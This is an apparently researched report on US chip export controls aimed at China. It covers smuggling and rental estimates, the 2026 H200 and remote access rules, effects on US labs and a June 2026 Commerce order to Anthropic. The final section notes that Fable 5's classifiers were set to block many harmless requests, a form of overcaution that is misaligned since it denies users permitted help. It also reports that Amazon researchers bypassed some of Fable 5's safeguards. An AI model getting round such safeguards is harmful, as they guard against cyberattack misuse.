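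Losses on the H20 are easier to measure, because Nvidia already had the chips and the orders. After the US began requiring export licenses for the chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. It could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. AMD took a charge of about $800 million for the MI308, its equivalent chip.

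By late 2026 Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 under license. Its licensed sales in the last quarter before it stopped shipping were a little over half its average quarterly revenue from China in fiscal 2025. The November remote access rule now also requires sellers to consider whom a data center will serve as well as who owns it.

The toolmakers expected large losses. Lam Research predicted in October 2022 that the new rule would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023 revenue. But company reports show that China soon made up a larger share of the toolmakers' business than before. The figures below are shares of total revenue, except for ASML's, which are shares of system sales.

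| Company | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 14% | 29% | 41% | 33% |
| Applied Materials | 28% | 27% | 37% | 30% |
| Lam Research | 31% | 26% | 42% | 34% |
| KLA | 29% | 27% | 43% | 33% |

The controls covered tools for advanced chips, but Chinese factories were spending heavily on equipment for older ones and had a reason to buy early, before the next rule. When companies asked for more time to prepare, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key tools and stockpile parts. Weak demand from customers elsewhere in 2023 also pushed up China's share. For three years the toolmakers' problem was closer to dependence on Chinese customers than to the loss of them, though they might have sold even more without the controls.

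The rules also imposed costs on companies that had no duties under them. China responded to the December 2024 rule by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting graphite exports, according to Holland & Knight (2024). Those costs fell on American manufacturers that needed the minerals.

### Penalties

The largest penalties of the period were for sales to buyers on the Entity List. In April 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million for supplying Huawei with more than 7 million drives. Seagate had made the drives abroad, but BIS held that the foreign direct product rule for Huawei covered them. Seagate's two main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei when the rule took effect, leaving Seagate as Huawei's only source of drives.

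In July 2025 Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in a joint settlement with the Justice Department and BIS. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold design tools to an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, whose supercomputers BIS links to nuclear weapons research. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, roughly twice the value of the shipments, over equipment it had sent through South Korea to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

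These cases concern conduct that began before October 2022, and none resulted from a miscalculated TPP. Investigations take years, so violations of the newer rules may still lead to penalties. For a company of Nvidia's size, a fine like Seagate's would be a small part of one quarter's revenue. An export ban or a prison sentence for an executive would be a more serious threat.

### The vendors' objection

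The vendors' main argument against the controls is that they help Chinese competitors. A Chinese customer that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on a better chip, while Nvidia has less to spend on research. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. Toolmakers add that foreign manufacturers will "design out" American parts to escape US licensing, a concern many companies raised about the 2022 rule.

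The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) partly accepted the point about design. In 2023 it said its licensing policy would consider how easily a buyer could replace the American item, and it gave manufacturers from allied countries more time to adjust. On Chinese competition, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) points out that Chinese leaders have sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. On this view, China would have funded Nvidia's competitors anyway, and selling China more chips would only have helped it in the meantime.

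The claim about research budgets has not held up well for Nvidia. Its total revenue rose from $27 billion to $130 billion in the three years to January 2025, so it did not lack money for research. The claim about Chinese competitors is stronger. Beijing's policy is older than the controls, but a government can more easily persuade companies to buy local chips when foreign ones are unavailable or could be cut off at any time.

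Those competitors' gains depend on whether they can make enough chips. Huawei could receive every order Nvidia loses and still be unable to fill them if Chinese factories lack lithography machines and HBM. The case for restricting chips therefore depends on the restrictions on tools and memory. The objection is stronger for toolmakers, because a Chinese factory can often replace an American etching or deposition machine with a Japanese or Chinese one.

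## How far Chinese buyers were constrained

How tightly the controls constrained Chinese labs and cloud firms depends on how much computing power they would have had without them. We can estimate this crudely from Nvidia's revenue. In the last fiscal year before the controls, customers in China and Hong Kong provided 26 percent of that revenue. If they had kept that share in the year to January 2025, they would have spent about $34 billion, twice the $17.1 billion they did spend. They also got weaker products for their money, since an H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP.

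This may overstate the effect, because American cloud companies might have outspent Chinese ones anyway. It also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies smuggled, rented abroad or bought from Huawei.

### Stockpiles and chips under the limits

Some Chinese companies bought chips early. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the AI developer DeepSeek, owned about 10,000 A100s before BIS controlled them. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly models designed to pass the 2022 test. BIS controlled those models two months later, before Nvidia could have delivered all the chips.

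The chips that reached China were useful. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote their software to work around the slow links between chips. Analysts estimate that Nvidia sold around a million H20s in 2024. In total processing performance (TPP), a million H20s equal only about 150,000 H100s, though their fast memory makes them more useful than that for running trained models.

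Stockpiles are hard to separate from ordinary purchases, and they lose value as American labs move to better chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that legal purchases and Chinese production together came to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip).

### Smuggling

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases or look for gaps in trade records. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) built a probabilistic model from known cases. Epoch AI, a research group, counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and investigative reporting described as diverted or missing, and allowed for undetected smuggling.

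Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman's *No Red Flags* (2026) uses trade statistics and private supply-chain data from their research firm, SemiAnalysis.

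| Estimate | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median about 140,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 |
| Juniewicz | 2024 and 2025 | About $3 billion of chips, through Malaysia alone |
| Nanos and colleagues | Through late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips |

The estimates use different units. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million of them. That is within Epoch's range, although it covers almost another year. At $40,000 each, $3 billion would buy 75,000 chips.

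Gaps between Chinese and Taiwanese trade records can have innocent causes. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it is going next, so they record a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia differently. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. Prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues found that the servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server.

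If Epoch's median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. So many chips got past the ban, but it still constrained buyers, who had to deal with intermediaries and do without Nvidia's normal support. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced restricted chips through channels including university purchases and Southeast Asian shipping routes. According to Chinese financing filings, Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned servers inside China from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

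### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent the same chips legally. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center operator in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to Alibaba, as long as neither the operator nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

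Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Alibaba was a major customer and reportedly lent it money, with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. An Nvidia audit could not find about 50,000 of the chips, and US officials suspect that some went to China. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips.

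Estimates of how much compute China rents are even less certain than estimates of smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the most China could be renting. American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, and Chinese firms could in principle rent much of what US labs do not use. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total computing power, including rented chips, at only 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's total.

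Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that in November 2026 researchers found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models. BIS had never allowed Blackwell data center chips into China, but the developers could have rented them abroad without anyone breaking the law.

### Chinese-made chips

Chinese chipmakers have gained a lot of their home market. In 2025 they held 41 percent of China's market for AI server chips and Nvidia held 55 percent, down from about 95 percent in 2022, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026).

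Developers have been slower to train models on Chinese chips. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* counts 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025, only two of them trained on Chinese chips. Former White House official David Feith said in 2026 testimony, published by the Hudson Institute, that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. A B300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so even Huawei's higher figure equals about 400,000 H100s.

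SemiAnalysis has been more optimistic about Chinese production. It estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. It also estimated that fewer than half of the 2025 wafers would be enough to make millions of Huawei processor dies. Both views can be right if the shortage is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Processor dies are of little use for AI without HBM, which Chinese companies could no longer freely import after December 2024.

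### What Chinese developers say, and how far behind they are

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge partly to training with less computing power. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

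Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak product or to persuade Beijing to allow imports. But Chinese companies have also paid smugglers and rented chips in several countries at once, which they would have had little reason to do if they had enough chips at home.

WireScreen cites an estimate from the research organization RAND that the United States has about ten times China's total AI computing capacity. The gap between models is much smaller. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

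A lab with a tenth of its rival's computing power can be only months behind because the computing power needed to match a result falls quickly. Researchers publish methods, software improves, and the second lab already knows that the approach works. American labs also use many of their chips to serve customers. Chinese developers have also used distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that this could undercut the chip controls, since developers can build on the abilities of American models.

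### The H200 rule of January 2026

In January 2026 BIS opened a legal route to chips much better than the H20. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of 15,824 (the same as the H100's) and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data center chips exceed both limits.

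A seller who wants case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, must meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- Exports will not delay any US customer's order or use up factory capacity needed for US customers.
- The total TPP of that product sent to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of the total shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
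- An independent US laboratory tests samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.
- The buyer is not a military user, has described its physical security, and screens anyone who will use the chips remotely.

The volume cap limits shipments to China to half of all US shipments since the product's launch, so if Nvidia had shipped 2 million H200s to American customers, it could send at most 1 million to China. The cap would stop growing once American customers switched to newer chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make that year.

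The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities abroad. Alibaba might therefore get a license to use H200s in Hangzhou, but probably not in its own data center in Malaysia. It could still rent better chips in Malaysia from another company.

Beijing then discouraged purchases and let in small batches under its own import licenses. Grunewald estimated in November that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China, about 4 percent of what the US rule might have allowed. By then, the Chinese government was limiting H200 imports more than the US was.

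### The remote access rule of November 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to chip renting in the summer of 2026. By August, a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026). The resulting rule took effect on November 19. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipments. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau.

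The rule requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. It covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

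An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is 758 H100s. TPP is based on whichever bit length gives the highest score, which for the newer B300 is 4 bits. In Nvidia's GB300 systems, each B300 performs about 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 60,000. That makes the limit 200 B300s, not enough to fill three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have been 2.7 times the limit.

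The rule counts "linked" data centers together, meaning those networked to share resources and balance workloads, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting its chips between two of them. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. Those chips would be more useful for running models than for training a large one, because there would be no fast links between sites. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their use changes, for example if a Thai data center that had served local banks starts renting most of its chips to ByteDance.

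According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires sellers to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, whoever will use them, unless the buyer qualifies as a US-headquartered company and the seller reports the transaction. It restored earlier license requirements for other countries from which chips might be diverted, and removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

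Data centers that were already over the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". For an operator in Johor, the main threat is losing access to the next generation of chips.

### The first weeks of the rule

Suppliers reacted before the deadline. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, according to Korean press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's research.

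The price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Rental prices should fall if Chinese customers are leaving the market, but a 7 percent drop could have other causes.

People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and missed that date. One of the people blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation, so it is weak evidence that limited access to chips held the company back. The same person said the new rule could push the release into 2027.

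China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures over the US data-center chip rule (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). The rule leaves some routes open to Chinese buyers. For example, Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

### Did the controls slow China or help it?

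One reading of this record is that the controls slowed China down. Chinese labs had fewer and worse chips than they wanted, paid more for them, and trained smaller models, and did so less often. Huawei could not make up the shortfall. On this view, Chinese labs stayed close to the frontier because of gaps in the controls, and closing those gaps will put them further behind. The reaction to the remote access rule supports this, since few companies would cancel billions of dollars of business over a service that customers could easily replace.

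The other reading is that the controls backfired. Scarcity pushed Chinese labs to get more from each chip, as DeepSeek did with its H800s, and gave Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia. Beijing's reluctance to allow H200 imports fits this reading, because a government whose only aim was to get its labs the best chips would have let them in. That reluctance also suggests that the effect is hard to reverse, because Chinese leaders had less reason to rely on an offer to resume supplies after seeing the United States cut them off.

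Both effects could occur, but at different times. China might have weaker models in 2027 and a stronger chip industry in 2035 than it would have had without the controls. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI development will be decisive could accept that trade, while someone who expects decades of competition might not.

The efficiency argument is also weakened because American labs can adopt the methods DeepSeek publishes and run them on far more chips. The controls would have helped Chinese labs overall only if scarcity produced improvements that outweighed the missing hardware, and the labs kept those improvements to themselves. The argument about domestic supply is stronger, because Huawei keeps its factories and customers.

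The price Chinese labs pay for the same computing power is one kind of evidence that could help separate the two readings. If an hour on an H100 costs about the same in Beijing as in California, including the cost of delays and poor support, the controls do not bind tightly. A large and lasting premium in Beijing would show that the controls do constrain Chinese buyers tightly.

It would also help to know what limits Huawei's output. If Huawei cannot make enough chips for its existing customers, more customers will do little to raise production in the short run, though they may still help pay for new factories. If it has unsold chips, the ban on Nvidia is giving it sales it would not otherwise make. If Beijing admitted H200s in large numbers soon after Chinese labs lost their rented chips, that would suggest that domestic chips could not replace the rented ones.

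The best test may be to compare Chinese labs that rented a large share of their computing power abroad with those that relied more on chips at home, after February 2027. If the labs that rented more fall behind the others, the loss of rented chips is a likely cause. The labs compared would have to have relied equally on distillation, because American companies are restricting that at the same time. If all Chinese labs fall behind together, it will be hard to tell which restriction was responsible.

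## What the controls asked of US frontier labs

From October 2022 to the end of 2024, a US frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Google) could buy chips, train a model and release it in the US without a license from BIS. We can see why by checking each step of a lab's work, in order, against the events that trigger a license.

### From buying chips to releasing a model

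The October 2022 license requirement from the Bureau of Industry and Security applied to exports, re-exports and transfers "to or within" China. It did not cover a US lab buying H100s and trucking them to a data center in Texas.

Next, the lab trains a model. The supercomputer rule applied only to machines of 100 petaflops or more that were in China or on their way there. About 1,500 H100s can reach that threshold. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 H100s in Memphis, Tennessee. That cluster had more than 60 times the threshold computing power, but xAI needed no BIS license to build or use it.

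When a lab sells a foreign customer access to a chatbot, the model stays on the lab's server and the customer receives only the answers. BIS had long held that hosting software on a US server for foreign users was not an export if they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Commerce departed from that practice in its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

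Some labs publish their model weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models. Published software and technology are mostly outside the EAR, so publishing the weights needed no license either. A lab that kept its weights private could also copy them to a server in Ireland without a license, because the Commerce Control List had no entry for model weights before January 2025. The general bans on dealing with sanctioned countries and listed buyers still applied.

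The chip controls did not limit the size of training runs, require safety tests or set conditions for releasing models. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that advanced AI models could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction and surveillance systems. But it was discussing Chinese actors' use of such models, and it responded by restricting more chips. BIS also said it had tried "not to undercut U.S. technology leadership", which the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) treats as necessary for national security. A 2023 executive order required labs to report their largest training runs, but under a different law.

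### The same chips in Texas, Malaysia and Shanghai

Suppose a supplier has an order for 1,000 H100s, worth about $30 million. Whether it needs a license depends on the destination, the year and, for Malaysia, the buyer. The table applies when the supplier has no reason to think anyone will send the chips on to China.

| Delivery | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
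| Texas, to a US lab | No license | No license | No license |
| Malaysia, to a US company | No license | No license | No license if the supplier reports the sale |
| Malaysia, to a local company | No license | No license | License |
| Malaysia, to a Chinese-owned company | No license | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
| Shanghai, to a Chinese company | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial | License, case-by-case review if the seller meets the conditions |

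The requirement for Chinese-owned buyers outside China dates from November 2023 and stayed in force throughout, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes. The new license requirement for Malaysia changed the middle rows again in November 2026.

The order also exceeds the remote access rule's limit of 12 million TPP, since a thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. So even for a US company in Malaysia, the supplier would need a license if it knew that the data center would rent all the chips to ByteDance for training models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shopper sees next.

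License terms for Shanghai have eased slightly since 2023. The H100 falls within the limits that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review, because it has the same TPP as the H200 and slower memory.

The Texas row is the same in all three periods. The lab there could order 100,000 chips and the answer would not change.

### Data centers in the Gulf

A lab that wants computing power abroad can depend on export licenses to get it. The October 2023 rule extended the chip license requirement to countries including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with no exception for American companies building there.

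Microsoft, which builds models and runs one of the largest cloud businesses, needed licenses to ship Nvidia chips to its data centers in the Emirates. In November 2025 it said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there under licenses from the Biden administration. The Trump administration had since approved the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft was using the chips to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own.

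Axios reported in December 2024 that one license required Microsoft to keep certain people out of the site, including those working for organizations headquartered in China. That duty falls on an American AI company, but it concerns who may use the building and the chips. The reported conditions did not include a requirement to test models.

OpenAI announced its own Gulf project, Stargate UAE, in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 would build a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The company that ships the chips normally applies for the export license, so OpenAI could lose computing power if the US government refused another company's application, a risk it could avoid by building in Texas.

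### Foreign engineers and foreign cloud customers

Many researchers at US labs are foreign citizens, but the main chip requirement of October 2022 did not cover deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the US. Other entries on the control list also cover chip technology, and these could matter to labs that design their own processors. For example, the October 2022 rule put less powerful AI chips, and the technology for them, under anti-terrorism controls that apply to Iran, Syria and North Korea. An Iranian engineer who already had lawful access to such technology could keep using it, but the employer needed a license to share any more. This could be a serious problem for the engineer, but it did not affect how the lab trained or released models.

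In January 2024 BIS also proposed a rule, under emergency economic powers instead of ECRA, to carry out Executive Order 14110's plan for cloud companies. It would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers and report, within 15 days, any transaction that could allow a foreign customer to train a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. BIS left the technical definition of such a model for later.

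BIS's proposed rule would have required US cloud providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models. Google is also a frontier lab. Amazon would not have had to report Anthropic for renting its chips to train a model of the same size. American customers might have had some extra paperwork, since providers would have had to ask all customers where they were from to identify the foreign ones. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule.

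### The AI Diffusion Rule and model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer than any earlier export control to imposing a standing duty on frontier labs. It would have required a lab to get a license or qualify for an exception before sending the weights of certain models to anyone abroad.

The control covered closed-weight models, those whose weights have not been published, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. That many operations would take 30,000 H100s about 14 weeks at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) put the threshold at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the rule covered no existing model. But the labs were about to pass the threshold. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that training xAI's Grok 3,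 released in February 2025, took more than 10^26 operations.

Open-weight models were exempt, and they could raise the threshold for closed ones. The control did not apply to a closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model. If Meta had published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have been controlled. BIS had no reason to control a closed model's weights if China could download a better model. When a lab trained an open-weight model further and kept the result private, the control applied only if the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the total.

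Most labs would have relied on an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. It let them send weights to facilities almost anywhere outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, if the facilities met standards for physical and data security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting. The rule also exempted these companies' regular permanent employees when they accessed the weights for their jobs, so a lab did not need a license for each foreign researcher.

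| What a US lab does with a covered model | What the rule would have required |
|---|---|
| Trains it and keeps the weights in Texas | Nothing |
| Lets foreign customers query it from Texas | Nothing |
| Publishes the weights | Nothing |
| Copies the weights to its own servers in Ireland or Brazil | Secure storage there |
| Sends the weights to a Brazilian company | A license, with a presumption of denial |

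The third row shows how much the controls differed from domestic safety regulation. A lab would have had to protect its weights in Dublin, but it could have published them online for anyone to download, including the Chinese military. A safety regulator would probably worry most about publication, since nobody can recall weights once people have copied them.

The reasons for the rule were closer to those for safety regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and could support powerful cyberattacks, and it mentioned non-state attackers as well as governments. Those attackers could include an American terrorist using an American chatbot. Yet the rule covered only where the model weights went, so a lab that kept them in the United States could let that terrorist use the model without breaking the rule.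 The rule was therefore aimed at foreign access, although its security standards might also have protected Americans from stolen models.

The rule could also have affected where American companies built data centers. A US company could apply for a general authorization to install chips in most of the world without a license for each shipment. In return, it had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, no more than 25 percent outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed up to 70,000 in the Emirates. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) finds "no precedent within the EAR" for such a location requirement. The requirement would have mattered most to companies that own many chips, such as Microsoft and Google, because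 the limits did not count rented chips.

The weights control would also have applied to foreign labs, because a new foreign direct product rule covered closed models trained abroad on chips subject to US controls. Gibson Dunn expected the rule to cover nearly all closed models trained abroad. A French lab that trained a model above the threshold in a French data center would have needed US permission to send the model's weights to a Brazilian customer. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce the rule or that foreign developers would learn of it.

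The companies disagreed about the rule in ways that match their businesses. Anthropic publicly supported the rule in April 2025 and asked for tighter limits on the chips that countries outside the allied group could buy without a license. Microsoft, which was building in those countries, asked the Trump administration to drop the caps on sales there but keep the security standards.

### How the rule ended

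BIS gave companies until January 15, 2026 to meet the security standards for stored weights, but in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The announcement did not itself remove the rule. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that the exception for model weights, with its storage conditions, was still in the federal code on August 7, 2026. Some accounts wrongly treat the 2025 announcement as a rescission.

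For 18 months, therefore, the rule was still law but the government had said it would ignore it, and companies had to decide how much of it to follow. According to the law firm Pillsbury, in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release announcing the change was itself a "rule".

The remote access rule of November 2026 formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the only export control written for the weights of frontier models. According to Morrison Foerster, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for companies that make or store those chips. BIS said the Diffusion Rule had "never been enforced", so in practice it never required a lab to do anything.

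### Did US labs gain from the controls?

The controls could have helped US labs by leaving more chips for American companies and by weakening Chinese competitors. There is only indirect evidence for these effects.

The case that the controls improved US labs' chip supply is weak for 2024. The rough estimate from Nvidia's revenue is that, without the controls, Chinese customers would have spent about $34 billion in the year to January 2025, enough to buy 1.1 million H100s at $30,000 each. With the controls, they bought around a million H20s. An H20 has a die as large as an H100's and also needs scarce high-bandwidth memory, so it takes about as much factory capacity to make. Nvidia may therefore have used almost as much capacity to serve China as it would have without the controls, while its Chinese customers got far less computing power. One reason the estimate is rough is that some of that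 revenue came from other products.

The gain was probably larger after the H20 restriction of April 2025. But the chips already made for China did not simply go to American data centers, and Nvidia had to write off much of that stock. Factories could switch to other products only for later orders.

By 2026 the US government was treating Chinese and American buyers as competing for the same chips, so the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register protected American orders. In 2025 the Senate had passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over China and other arms-embargoed countries. Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported it, which suggests they expected to get more chips. Nvidia opposed it and said the company never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. Congress left the Act out of the final defense bill.

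There is better evidence that the controls weakened rivals, since Chinese labs were short of computing power for serving customers as well as for training. In February 2025, weeks after its R1 model became famous worldwide, DeepSeek temporarily stopped letting business users add credit to their accounts because it was short of servers. Some of those customers presumably went to American companies. The US labs also gave up little, since OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their services in China anyway.

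It is harder to say how much this helped US labs. Demand for AI grew so quickly that the leading ones were often short of chips themselves, and a lab that cannot serve all its own customers gains little when a competitor loses some. Chinese labs' shortage of chips may also have increased competition from free models. A Chinese lab without enough servers has an extra reason to publish its weights, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips. American labs have to compete with those free models on price, and the chip controls do not stop American companies from downloading them.

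## The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting foreign access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans. Americans had never before lost access to a US lab's model because of an export control. The department withdrew the order after 18 days and no court ruled on it, so the government's authority to use export controls this way remains unsettled.

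### The release and the order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic considered the model better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so it gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. It sold Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that might help an attacker. To leave a margin for error, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too.

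Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered customers abroad, foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, but not permanent residents. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

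News accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, said he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters said he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would get the models. Both can be right if the letter cited a risk without giving evidence for it. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details and that it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass.

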